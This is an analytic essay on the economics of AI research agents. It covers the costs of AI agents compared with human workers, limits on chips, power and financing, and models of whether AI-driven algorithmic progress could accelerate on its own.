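METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures their progress by "time horizon", the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Time horizons have grown exponentially for years. In a December 2025 essay, *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord points out that the cost of the tasks may have grown too. Over seven years, models became about 4,000 times larger and wrote about 100,000 times as many tokens per task. If task length and cost both triple every year, AI remains equally expensive relative to people. If cost grows faster, METR's time horizons will grow faster than the length of tasks anyone would pay AI to do.

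Ord converts the costs into an hourly rate by dividing the cost of a task at a model's time horizon by the hours a person would take. If a model has a two-hour horizon and a two-hour task costs $20 to run, its rate is $10 an hour, even if it finishes in ten minutes. Ord reads the costs from a METR chart of each model's time horizon against spending. Each model has a "sweet spot" where its hourly rate is lowest, and beyond it extra spending lengthens the horizon less and less.

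| | Hourly rate at the sweet spot or on shorter tasks | Hourly rate on tasks near the model's limit |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 |
| GPT-5 | $13 (45-minute tasks) | $120 (2-hour tasks) |
| o3 | $40 | $350 (1.5-hour tasks) |
| Human engineer | $120 | $120 |

Models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour. Ord considers this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, and expects practical use of agents to fall further and further behind METR's trend.

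The data behind this conclusion are limited. The chart covers only a few models, and METR seems to have estimated the prices of OpenAI's models from an older model's prices. Ord suspects that the true costs of OpenAI's models are several times lower, which matters because they have the highest rates in the comparison.

Dividing the spending limit in METR's chart by the length of a typical task also makes that task look too expensive. The chart applies the same limit to every task and counts a run that exceeds it as a failure. A model's time horizon depends partly on its successes on much longer tasks, so the limit has to be high enough to pay for those. METR's published token counts for individual runs allow a more direct calculation. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours cost a median of $1.29, but its time horizon reaches that range only with a limit of more than $10 per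 task.

By the same calculation, successful runs near a model's time horizon cost about 3% of what a person would, and this share has not risen from one leading model to the next. The 3% is probably too low for tasks in general, since models may succeed mostly on the cheap ones. Failed runs also cost money, especially with OpenAI's early reasoning models. But these distortions could hide an upward trend only if they had grown over time, and there is little sign of that. The token counts are therefore better evidence about the trend than Ord's reading of the chart.

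Epoch AI makes a different objection, which would hold even if Ord's figures were right. The comparison includes only models that were among the best when they came out, so it leaves out how much cheaper the same work becomes later. If costs fall by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, o3's $350 an hour would drop to the human rate of $120 in six to eight months, and work that at first cost ten times the human rate would reach that rate in 12 to 17 months. High initial costs would then delay the use of AI research workers without preventing it. Ord also expects a delay, but thinks it will grow longer.

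For any one model, however, cost can rise exponentially with the length of the task, because longer tasks fail more often. Suppose an agent costs $5 for each hour of human work it attempts, and has an even chance of getting through each hour without a fatal mistake. A one-hour task takes two attempts on average and costs $10. An eight-hour task takes an average of 256 attempts at $40 each, or $10,240, while a person would cost $1,200. For long tasks like this, better reliability can save far more than cheaper compute. Halving the price would still leave the agent at $5,120, but doubling its time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, to two hours would cut the average to 16 attempts and the cost to $640.

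OpenAI's agents seem to lose reliability more slowly than in this example. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without human help. If the risk of failure were the same in every hour, doubling a task's length would square the success rate, and 46% would fall to 21%. But researchers choose which long tasks to hand over and probably pick those that suit the agents, so the success rate on randomly selected long tasks would be lower.

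### Two known bills

In July 2026, Anthropic described an attack on HAWK, a proposed US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge. Its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found a way to effectively halve the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took the model 60 hours and cost about $100,000, or roughly $1,700 an hour. That hourly rate is more than ten times that of the $300,000-a-year researcher, but $100,000 would pay for only four months of that person's time. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding the attack, so the model was probably the cheaper way to find it.

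However, the bill covers only one successful project. It excludes the human researcher's time and whatever Anthropic may have spent on similar projects that failed. If only one such project in ten succeeded, each success would cost $1 million.

Running an agent can cost much less for routine software work. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* describes how Peter Steinberger, who created the open-source agent OpenClaw, ran up the bill with 100 agents. Each agent cost about $13,000 a month, or about $3,000 in an optimised version of the same operation. That comes to $18 or $4 an hour if the agents work around the clock, and more per hour of work if they are often idle. Over a year, one agent would cost $156,000 or $36,000, so depending on how the user sets up the agents, an AI worker can cost about half as much as a $300,000 employee or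 about an eighth as much.

### The price at which an AI worker replaces a person

A low hourly rate doesn't make an agent cheaper than a person if it often fails or if someone has to spend a long time checking its work. Let w be the hourly cost of a person, h the hours a person would need for a task, p the agent's chance of success, and v the hours a person spends instructing the agent and checking one attempt. An attempt that costs c is worth making if

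c + w × v < p × w × h

The left side is the full cost of the attempt, and the right side is the human labour it saves on average. The highest price at which the agent is worth using is therefore

c = w × (p × h − v)

This price is the same whether the firm gives a failed task to a person or keeps trying with the agent, as long as each new attempt has the same chance of success.

A three-hour task costs $450 when done by a person who costs $150 an hour. In March 2026, OpenAI's agents completed 23% of tasks of about this length without help. If the same person spent half an hour checking each attempt, it was worth paying at most $29 for one. At October's success rate of 46%, the maximum was $132. This break-even price rose more than fourfold when the success rate doubled, because the checking time stayed the same.

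Success rates also vary by kind of work. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI put them at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs models for users. The table applies these rates and the 46% to a three-hour task.

| Chance of success | No checking | 30 minutes of checking | 1 hour of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (inference and serving code) | $113 | $38 | not worth using even if free |
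| 46% (average for tasks of 2 to 4 hours) | $207 | $132 | $57 |
| 79% (monitoring training runs) | $356 | $281 | $206 |

In its September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether its agents had succeeded, and left out cases with an uncertain outcome. The success rates are therefore estimates, and a small error in them can matter when checking takes up most of the gain. The rates also count only unaided successes. An agent that fails alone may still save time if a person can correct it with a short instruction, and the break-even price would then be higher than in the table.

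The same reasoning shows how much work OpenAI's agents must do to pay for themselves. Suppose a researcher who costs $150 an hour spends two hours a day instructing and checking agents that succeed 46% of the time:

| Researcher's agent use | Human work the same money would buy | Human work the agents must replace | Work the agents must attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, $600 a day | 4 hours | 6 hours | 13 hours |
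| 90th percentile, $7,000 a day | 47 hours | 49 hours | 106 hours |

The median researcher's agents could plausibly attempt 13 hours of work a day. For a heavy user at the 90th percentile, two hours of checking would leave about one minute for each hour of attempted work, which is too little for anything that needs careful reading. If the researcher costs $500 an hour ($1 million a year), the heavy user's agents need to attempt only 35 hours of work to justify their cost. Agents are easier to justify where the people they replace are expensive, provided those people don't have to spend much of the day checking the agents' work.

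A company may also pay more than the break-even price. The formula compares an agent with a person the company could hire instead, but no suitable person may be available, or the result may be urgent. The most the company should pay is then the value of the result, which for a leading AI company could be far above a researcher's wages. So OpenAI's heaviest users may be spending sensibly even if their agents cost more than people would for the same work.

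Checking time varies between tasks at least as much as success does. A computer can check a formal proof in seconds, although a person still has to confirm that it proves the right statement. A researcher may need days to find out whether a line of research is promising. Even the best models need supervision in ordinary office work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that none of the six models it tested in November 2026, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the organisation's standard for an employee on real tasks from its own work. Mistakes that slip through checking add to the cost. The added cost is small for a trial experiment but could be very large for an error in a model's final training run.

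As the price of a fixed capability falls, the cost of an attempt comes to matter less than these differences. For the three-hour task with a 46% chance of success and half an hour of checking, cutting the cost of an attempt from $50 to $5 raises the average saving from $82 to $127. Cutting it from $5 to nothing adds only $5. Once attempts cost almost nothing, the agent is still worth using only if p × h exceeds v, and cheaper compute helps only if it also makes the agent more reliable or its work easier to check.

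## How fast chips, power and finance can expand

Even if an AI research worker costs less than a person, a laboratory can't use one without chips to run it on. Today's prices apply only to roughly today's number of instances. If demand for AI workers grows faster than the supply of chips, prices will rise, however little it costs to copy the weights.

### Who gains when chips are scarce

Suppose a region has 1,000 chips. Each runs one instance of an AI model and costs its owner $2 an hour in power and wear. Five thousand laboratories want an instance, and they bid the price up to $10 an hour, at which only 1,000 are still willing to pay. A developer then publishes a better model for free, which doubles the value of an hour's work to every laboratory. There are still only 1,000 instances, so bidding raises the price to $20. The chip owners' profit per chip rises from $8 to $18 an hour, although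 they did nothing to improve the model. Laboratories that valued the work at more than $10 gain too, but the one that was barely willing to pay $10 is no better off, and the developer earns nothing.

Economists call this extra income a scarcity rent, and it lasts only as long as the shortage. Once manufacturers can supply enough chips, competition pushes the price back towards $2, and the laboratories get the benefit of the better model.

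In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent the Colossus 1 data centre and part of a second site from xAI, a rival developer, for up to $15 billion a year. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), that is more than Anthropic spent on compute in 2025 and may include a large premium. xAI could collect this rent even if nobody wanted its models. The same article reports that the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen by about 30% by May. Ownership of compute is also becoming more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that five large technology companies held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

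### Supply and demand for tokens

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) compares the number of tokens the world's chips can produce with the number people want. To estimate supply, Epoch AI supposed that the newest Nvidia chips all ran Kimi K2.6, then the most capable open-weight model. Nvidia had sold 3.4 million of these chips by the end of 2025, and they made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power.

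A model handles a request in two stages. It reads the whole input at once, which takes a great deal of arithmetic. It then writes the output one token at a time, and for each token the chips have to fetch the weights, about 500 gigabytes, from memory. One fetch can serve many users. If each request has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, a rack of 72 ideal chips needs this long to serve B users, whichever is longer:

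arithmetic: 0.0015 × B seconds

memory: 0.87 + 0.0005 × B seconds

The rack would take 0.87 seconds to write 1,000 tokens for a single user, a rate of about 1,150 tokens a second. With 870 users, it would take 1.3 seconds to write 1,000 tokens for each of them, or about 670,000 tokens a second in total. Beyond 870 users, the speed of the chips' arithmetic limits total output, so adding users only makes everyone wait longer. Real chips are slower than this calculation implies. Epoch AI fitted the calculation to 111 measured runs, estimated that such a rack writes about 400,000 tokens a second, and then scaled that figure up to all the racks sold.

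Capacity depends heavily on how much the model has to read, and agents that work on large projects read a lot. On the demand side, Epoch AI asked how many tokens software engineers would use if everyone who works with AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Apple or Meta. The answer was between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. Epoch AI expects capacity to grow 3.4-fold a year, while the available measures of token use have grown about tenfold. At those rates, demand would catch up with supply after the following times:

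| Tokens read for every 1,000 written | Capacity (tokens written per second) | Time to catch up from 200 million | Time to catch up from 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 4.3 years | 1.5 years |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 3.2 years | 5 months |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 10 months | already short |

The range is wide because the starting level of demand is very uncertain. Epoch AI also warns that nobody outside the companies knows how large the models behind today's token counts are or how request lengths have changed, and that many prices changed over the same period.

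The two growth rates also measure different things. The tenfold figure counts tokens that companies actually served, so they must have found the capacity by using smaller models, more efficient software or idle chips. The 3.4-fold figure holds the model fixed and excludes those savings, so the gap between the two overstates how fast a shortage develops. However, token counts understate demand because they exclude requests that people would have made if they had not run into a limit. Anthropic had already reduced its customers' quotas at busy hours. That reduction and the 30% rise in chip rental prices are more direct evidence of a shortage in the spring of 2026 than the extrapolation is.

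By autumn, better measurements of supply were available. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Li (2026) explains in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* that the index behind the higher figure also accounts for memory and the links between chips. These matter a great deal for agents because writing tokens depends on fetching data quickly. Long agent sessions now dominate commercial inference, according to Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) in *AgentX*, so the higher figure is probably the better guide to how many AI workers the chips can support. But even if capacity for agents keeps growing 4.6-fold a year, demand that grows tenfold a year will more than double relative to supply each year.

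Growth in chip production has slowed since 2023. Epoch AI finds that the computing power added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

Most of the 2.5-fold growth seems to come from spending by the largest buyers, which has risen by about 70% a year, and chip performance per dollar, which has risen by about 49% a year (1.7 × 1.49 ≈ 2.5). If spending stopped growing, the capacity added each year would still grow by about 50% a year, but it would take about 21 months to double instead of nine.

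*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that the chips produced in two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones. If data centres were ready to house the chips and a tenth of them went to research, the most capable models could supply between a few million and tens of millions of AI workers, compared with roughly 10 million human researchers.

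### From packaging plants to power lines

A data centre needs chips, memory, power and buildings in nearly fixed proportions. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) describes a typical campus that draws 200 megawatts and holds about 1,170 racks. Each rack needs about 142 kilowatts, so a developer with twice as many racks but no more power cannot run more AI instances. In the short run, the elasticity of substitution between these inputs is close to zero, so the scarcest one limits how fast computing capacity can grow.

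The first limit is chip packaging. A specialised plant joins the several pieces of silicon in an AI chip on one base so that data can move quickly between the processor and its memory. The International Energy Agency (IEA) lists a shortage of packaging among the constraints on data centres, along with shortages of memory and power equipment and delays in grid connections. Asianet Newsable reported these IEA projections, from November 2026, in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*.

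AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers make by stacking memory chips. Li and Bye consider it the main limit on how many AI chips the industry can make, and they based their estimate of the number of agents on projected shipments of this memory through 2027. Prices reflect the shortage. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, US Federal Reserve staff Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) report that prices of memory chips and some other data-centre inputs have surged. Software has also become more expensive, perhaps partly because of new AI features, and together these increases raised headline inflation. They expect that input prices may rise further for a time because demand exceeds what factories can make. Because of these price increases, dollar figures for AI investment overstate how fast the number of machines is growing.

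Developers also need electricity to run their chips. AI already draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Most of this load falls on the United States, which has received 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The IEA expects the world's data centres to double their electricity use to about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies, with AI facilities accounting for three quarters of the increase. It also warns that planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can support, and that some of them will never be built.

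Van Nieuwerburgh expects much more growth than the IEA, with the United States completing 183 gigawatts of AI data centres by 2032. Running continuously, these would use about 1,600 terawatt-hours a year. The IEA's forecast implies that AI's annual electricity use worldwide will rise by about 375 terawatt-hours by 2030, enough to run about 43 gigawatts continuously. The extra two years and some idle capacity explain part of the difference, but probably not most of it. If the IEA is right about the grids, many of the projects Van Nieuwerburgh counts will finish late or not at all.

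Some developers could avoid the grid by building their own gas-fired power stations, but they would need turbines. The Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks, reports in its *Annual Economic Report 2026* that makers of gas turbines for natural-gas compressors had order backlogs of three to five years even before the war in Iran. Turbines for power stations are similar machines, so their backlogs may also be long.

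Paying more for power equipment does little to shorten these delays. Of the $8.2 billion that a 200-megawatt campus costs, about $5.6 billion goes on computing equipment, $2.2 billion on the building and $0.4 billion on additional power infrastructure. If power infrastructure doubled in price, the campus would cost only 5% more. But chips get about 49% more performance per dollar each year, so computing equipment that sits idle for a year loses about a third of its value, or $1.8 billion in this example. Developers would pay several times the normal price for a connection one year earlier, if one were available.

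Construction and installation also take time. Manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that 16 million of these were in operation if installation took three months, and only 12 million if it took six. Builders can still move fast where land, power and equipment are all available. The computing power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, but a whole country may not be able to keep up that pace.

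### Paying for the expansion

Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that one gigawatt of AI data centre costs about $41 billion. At that price, 183 gigawatts would cost $7.5 trillion. Rising costs, and spending on a further 118 gigawatts that developers would finish after 2032, bring the total for 2025–2032 to $10.3 trillion, an average of 3.63% of US GDP a year. The Anthropic-Amazon campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, cost less, at about $32 billion per gigawatt ($35 billion for 1.1 gigawatts), perhaps because it uses Amazon's own chips.

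Even at the lower price, the expansion would be larger than any earlier US infrastructure boom. The shares below come from *史上最大投资潮*, 许's Chinese report of a podcast interview with Van Nieuwerburgh.

| US investment boom | Average share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| Electrification | 0.5% |
| Canals | 0.66% |
| Interstate highways | 1.1% |
| Internet and optical fibre | 1.1% |
| Railways, 1870–1890 | 2.2% |
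| AI data centres, 2025–2032 (projected) | 3.63% |

If the economy grew by 4% a year after inflation, the AI share would fall to about 3%. So if AI raised growth quickly, its infrastructure would be somewhat easier to afford, but most of the money has to come before that growth.

Until recently, the largest technology companies could pay for data centres out of their profits. Investment by Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet rose from $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025. Van Nieuwerburgh expects it to exceed $800 billion in 2026, which would be more than the cash their businesses bring in. BIS's *Financing the AI boom* (2026) also concludes that firms will have to borrow much more, with private lenders playing a rapidly growing role.

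Borrowing increases the money available for investment but makes that investment more sensitive to disappointing results. Meta's Hyperion data centre has about $27 billion of debt against $30 billion of assets, so a 10% fall in the value of the assets would wipe out the owners' stake. Meta rents the site on a series of four-year leases, but lenders are repaid over a much longer period, so they depend on Meta renewing or on its guarantee of part of the site's value.

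Investors who expect faster growth may also demand higher returns, which raises the cost of the capital needed to produce that growth. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) use current investment to infer how much growth investors expect. In their model, the safe interest rate rises by about half a percentage point, and the extra return that shareholders require for taking risk rises by about three points. Together, these increases of 3.5 points would require a $41 billion campus financed entirely by shareholders to earn $1.4 billion more profit a year.

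Leading developers can outgrow the rest of the industry for a while. OpenAI's compute has grown about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for the world's total stock in 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined 20% share and kept growing at these rates, they would use about 80% of the world's AI compute within five years. After that, their compute could grow no faster than the industry's. For their compute to keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its spending every year, even with better chips. If spending started at $1 trillion in 2027 and only doubled each year, it would reach $16 trillion in 2031, about half of today's US GDP.

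No forecaster in the industry seems to expect AI investment to grow faster than it does now. The highest forecasts cited in Reuters' *AI boom poses new financial stability risks, BIS head says* (2026) have global AI investment rising from about $500 billion to $4 trillion by 2030, or roughly 68% a year, which would continue the present pace. If spending levelled off, progress would still continue, because companies would go on adding chips each year and the chips would keep improving.

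### Whether consumers have to keep up

*Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026) drops the assumption, made in most growth models, that someone will buy whatever the economy can produce. In its model, as AI takes over a growing share of tasks, income moves from workers, who spend most of it, to owners of capital, who invest more of theirs. Firms pay for further innovation only if they expect to sell enough to recover the cost.

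Suppose automation raises the share of output that an economy invests from 20% to 60%, so the share it consumes falls from 80% to 40%. Output then has to double to keep consumer spending at its old level. If output rises by only half, consumer spending falls by 25%, and a firm whose profits depend on that spending has less reason to innovate, even though the economy is bigger.

BIS uses this model to compare four possible futures. In the first, growth stays at its historical 2% a year. In the second, it rises permanently by a fixed amount. In the third, AI-driven growth reinforces itself, so the growth rate keeps rising and labour's share of income falls towards zero. In the fourth, a demand bottleneck, growth rises for a time but then falls below 2% as firms stop automating because the market no longer justifies it.

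The weak point is the assumption that innovation depends on consumers, because investment is spending too. A company that designs a better turbine or a cheaper memory chip sells it to other firms, and its market grows as the investment share rises. In the BIS simulations, the strength of this dependence is an adjustable setting, and BIS acknowledges that its true value is unknown. Consumer demand could also be supported if owners of capital consumed more or governments redistributed some of their income. At 3.63% of GDP, AI investment is still far too small to shrink the consumer market in this way, so the bottleneck may limit a highly automated economy but has little bearing on the next few years.

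### From fixed supply to machines that build machines

Over a few months, the supply of chips is almost fixed, and extra spending mostly raises prices. The elasticity of supply measures how much more producers make when the price rises by 1%. With an elasticity of 0.2, a 50% rise in spending on chips buys 7% more chips and raises prices by 40%. With an elasticity of 4, it buys 38% more chips and raises prices by 8%. Building factories and power stations and training technicians takes years, so the elasticity should be low at first and much higher later.

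The timing of a jump in AI's abilities therefore matters. Suppose a developer releases a model next month that can do the work of an excellent scientist. At first, existing chips limit the number of instances, and research can get more chips only by taking them from other uses. Chip owners collect most of the early rent. High chip prices then fund new packaging lines and power stations, and several years later the number of AI scientists can be many times larger.

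In the long run, everything a data centre needs is itself a product of other machines and of people's work. If machines could do all of that work, their number would grow at a rate that depends on three things:

growth rate = share of output reinvested × output per machine − rate of wear

Output per machine here means the number of new machines that each existing one can make in a year, after paying for materials and energy. For example, a robot might cost $100,000, including its share of factories, mines and power stations, and produce $50,000 worth of new machines a year. If robots wear out at 10% a year and all their output goes into making more of them, their number grows by 40% a year. If only a fifth does, new robots just replace the worn-out ones and the number doesn't grow. Halving the robot's cost to $50,000 would raise growth in that case from zero to 10%.

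Software alone can't close this loop. AI agents can design a substation or plan a building site, but somebody still has to dig the trenches and connect the cables. Robots would turn construction and maintenance labour into an input that the economy can build up by investing. Their skills would also be non-rival, since every compatible robot could run the same software.

How soon this could happen is very uncertain, and evidence on where robots can replace people is mixed. Rees (2026), in *Old workers, young machines*, finds that AI and robots can take over jobs most easily in industries such as finance, and less easily in agriculture and health care. Finance needs few robots, which suggests that software is ahead of physical automation. Robots would also need chips, memory and electricity, so until there were enough of them to speed up construction, they would compete with data centres for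 the same scarce parts.

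## Whether better software can stand in for more hardware in AI research

Chip factories, power stations and robots take years to build, but a better algorithm can run on chips a developer already owns. If AI systems that do research find such algorithms, the same hardware can run more of these systems, or more capable ones, which can then look for the next improvement. This software-only feedback loop could speed up AI progress long before the supply of chips caught up, but only if the research does not also need more hardware.

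### Progress on a fixed stock of chips

Suppose a developer's chips can run 100,000 AI research workers, and these workers find a way to run the same model with half the compute. The developer can now run 200,000 on the same chips. Progress speeds up if the 200,000 workers can halve the compute again in less time than the 100,000 took, which depends on how much harder the second halving is.

In the idea production function, research effort now grows in proportion to software efficiency, A:

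growth rate of software efficiency = A^λ × A^(−β)

Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, or in other words if λ/β is above 1. Forecasters often call this ratio r. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles, in the long run, for each doubling of research effort. If λ is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months, later doublings take this long:

| | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.25 |
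|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second | 7.1 | 6 | 5.2 |
| Third | 8.5 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Fourth | 10.1 | 6 | 4.0 |
| Fifth | 12.0 | 6 | 3.4 |

At r = 1.25, the equation implies infinitely many doublings in just under four years, so some factor it leaves out would have to stop them.

Eth and Davidson argued in 2025 that this loop could overcome the growing difficulty of finding improvements once AI can do all AI research. They based their argument on the past record of AI software. The usual way to estimate r, as described in Davidson's *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), is to divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. If efficiency doubled three times while inputs doubled twice, r would be 1.5.

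The data behind such estimates come from years when developers added both staff and chips for experiments. In a software-only loop, the number of AI workers would multiply while the number of chips stayed the same, and the past data do not show what happens in that case.

### Experiments also need chips

Researchers usually have to train a model with a new training method to find out whether it works. If a developer has enough chips for 100 such experiments a month, having ten times as many researchers may only lengthen the wait to run them. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) make the extreme assumption that experimental compute is the only input to algorithmic progress. In their model, adding a million AI research workers without adding chips would not speed up that progress.

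Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far researchers can replace experiments. In the notation used here, their equation is

rate of algorithmic improvement = θ × A^(1−β) × F(K, L)^λ

K is the compute for research, L is the work of human and AI researchers, and θ is a constant. F combines K and L into research effort, with an elasticity of substitution σ between them. The number of AI researchers grows in proportion to A, and everything else stays fixed. The condition for explosive growth then depends on σ:

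| Elasticity between compute and researchers | Condition for explosive growth |
|---|---|
| σ below 1 | β < 0 |
| σ = 1 | λ × (researchers' weight in research effort) > β |
| σ above 1 | λ > β |

The first condition, a negative β, means that ideas get easier to find, so a constant number of human researchers would already be enough for explosive growth. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, so in their model a software-only explosion needs a σ of at least 1.

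They estimated σ from the choices of four developers. When wages rise relative to the price of compute, a company that can easily replace staff with chips will buy many more chips per employee, and one that can't will keep roughly the same mix. The equation they fitted was

log(compute per employee) = constant + σ × log(wage ÷ price of compute)

The data cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, which makes 27 yearly observations. Headcounts come from a business database, chip prices from rental rates, and wages from company accounts and sources such as job postings.

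This first version gave a σ of 2.58, which would make researchers and compute good substitutes. Whitfill and Wu then replaced compute with the number of experiments close in size to the developer's largest training runs. Each of these experiments takes more compute as models grow. With this change, the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. An elasticity can't be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers without adding experiments contributes nothing.

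The same history can support both results. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and a developer responds by using 100 times as much compute per researcher. Measured in compute, the developer has moved heavily towards the cheaper input, and σ is 2. Now suppose its largest training runs also grew 100-fold. Each researcher can then run the same number of near-frontier experiments as before, although each experiment costs ten times as much relative to wages. Measured in near-frontier experiments, the mix did not change despite the large change in price, so σ is 0.

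Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds each developer's number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they acknowledge that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result. If the first estimate described research correctly, adding the size of training runs to the equation should not have changed the result, but σ fell from 2.58 to about zero. Developers may have bought so much compute because larger models work better, not because compute replaced staff.

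The bottleneck may also matter less than the condition for σ below 1 suggests, because a better algorithm can reduce the compute that experiments need. If it halves the compute for each experiment and each AI worker, both inputs double and the condition goes back to λ > β. But this works only if the developer keeps its models equally capable. If it uses all the saved compute to train a more capable model, the compute needed for each near-frontier experiment grows as fast as the algorithms improve, so the number of these experiments does not rise.

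AI research could speed up a lot even if compute is a real bottleneck. If compute and researchers have equal weight, unlimited researchers can at most double research effort when σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two, is 0.5. The limit rises to 16 times when σ is 0.8 and to 512 times when it is 0.9. An estimate that only placed σ below 1 would therefore rule out an explosion in the model, but it wouldn't be enough to tell whether AI research could become twice as fast or a hundred times as fast.

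### Adding up the loops

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), including Whitfill and Wu, take an approach that does not require knowing the exact form of F. They ask whether AI progress has a "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that its growth rate would keep rising even if staff and chips stopped growing. Complete automation of research would not guarantee this, because the difficulty of finding improvements could grow faster than the AI researchers' ability to find them.

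They represent AI research as a network of inputs and outputs, with an elasticity for each link. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it, and the total is the sum over all loops. The basic model has two loops. In one, existing algorithms make the next improvement easier or harder to find, which contributes 1 − β. In the other, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. Acceleration sustains itself if

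(1 − β) + (response of discoveries to capability × response of capability to efficiency) > 1

Suppose β is 0.8, so the first loop contributes 0.2. If a 1% gain in efficiency makes AI 2% more capable, and each 1% of capability raises the rate of discovery by 0.5%, the second loop contributes 1. The total is 1.2, and progress accelerates. If a shortage of experiments later cuts that 0.5% to 0.3%, the second loop contributes 0.6, the total falls to 0.8, and progress slows down.

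To compare the condition with data, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange it into three factors:

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

The first factor is the ratio Davidson calls r. They take it to be 1, because algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year and so have staff and experimental compute. For the third factor, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. Doubling training compute has added about 4.5 points to a model's score, so a 1% increase adds about 0.065 points. They assume a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency does the same.

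That leaves the second factor. If each additional point raises research effort by 15%, then 0.065 points raise it by about 1%, which leads to another 1% gain in efficiency, just enough to sustain the loop. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met this condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

They estimate that the actual gain is about 9% per point. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, together with Anthropic's first coding agent, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a survey published in April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity from AI. That works out to about 9% per point, since 1.09^16 is about 4.

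### How firm the 15% and the 9% are

The threshold depends heavily on the estimate of algorithmic progress. The table repeats the calculation for the other estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list, still assuming that research effort triples every year.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Gain in research effort per point needed |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (first stage of training, small models) | 42% |
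| 2.5-fold (first stage, largest models) | 18% |
| 3-fold (first stage, the figure they use) | 15% |
| 3.5-fold (all stages) | 13% |
| 10-fold (all stages) | 7% |

With the tenfold estimate, a gain of 9% per point would be enough. But research effort may be growing faster than assumed. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort were growing ninefold a year, with efficiency still tripling, r would be 0.5 and the threshold would be about 31%.

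The 9% probably overstates the average gain since early 2025. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also measures how much faster people do their own tasks, which are only part of research. If labour and compute were equally important and σ were 1, four times the labour would only double research effort, or raise it by about 4% per point. METR (2026), reviewing an Anthropic risk report, found that an earlier survey of the company's staff gave little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and such surveys rarely produce well-calibrated answers.

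The gain per point may also have risen recently, which an average would not show. If the whole fourfold gain had come during the last 8 of the 16 points, the gain would be 19% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the figure to be increasing, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic's staff informally reported a twelvefold gain from internal models by November 2026. An increase from fourfold to twelvefold would reach 15% per point if the newer models were no more than seven points better, though the twelvefold figure has the same weaknesses as the older survey.

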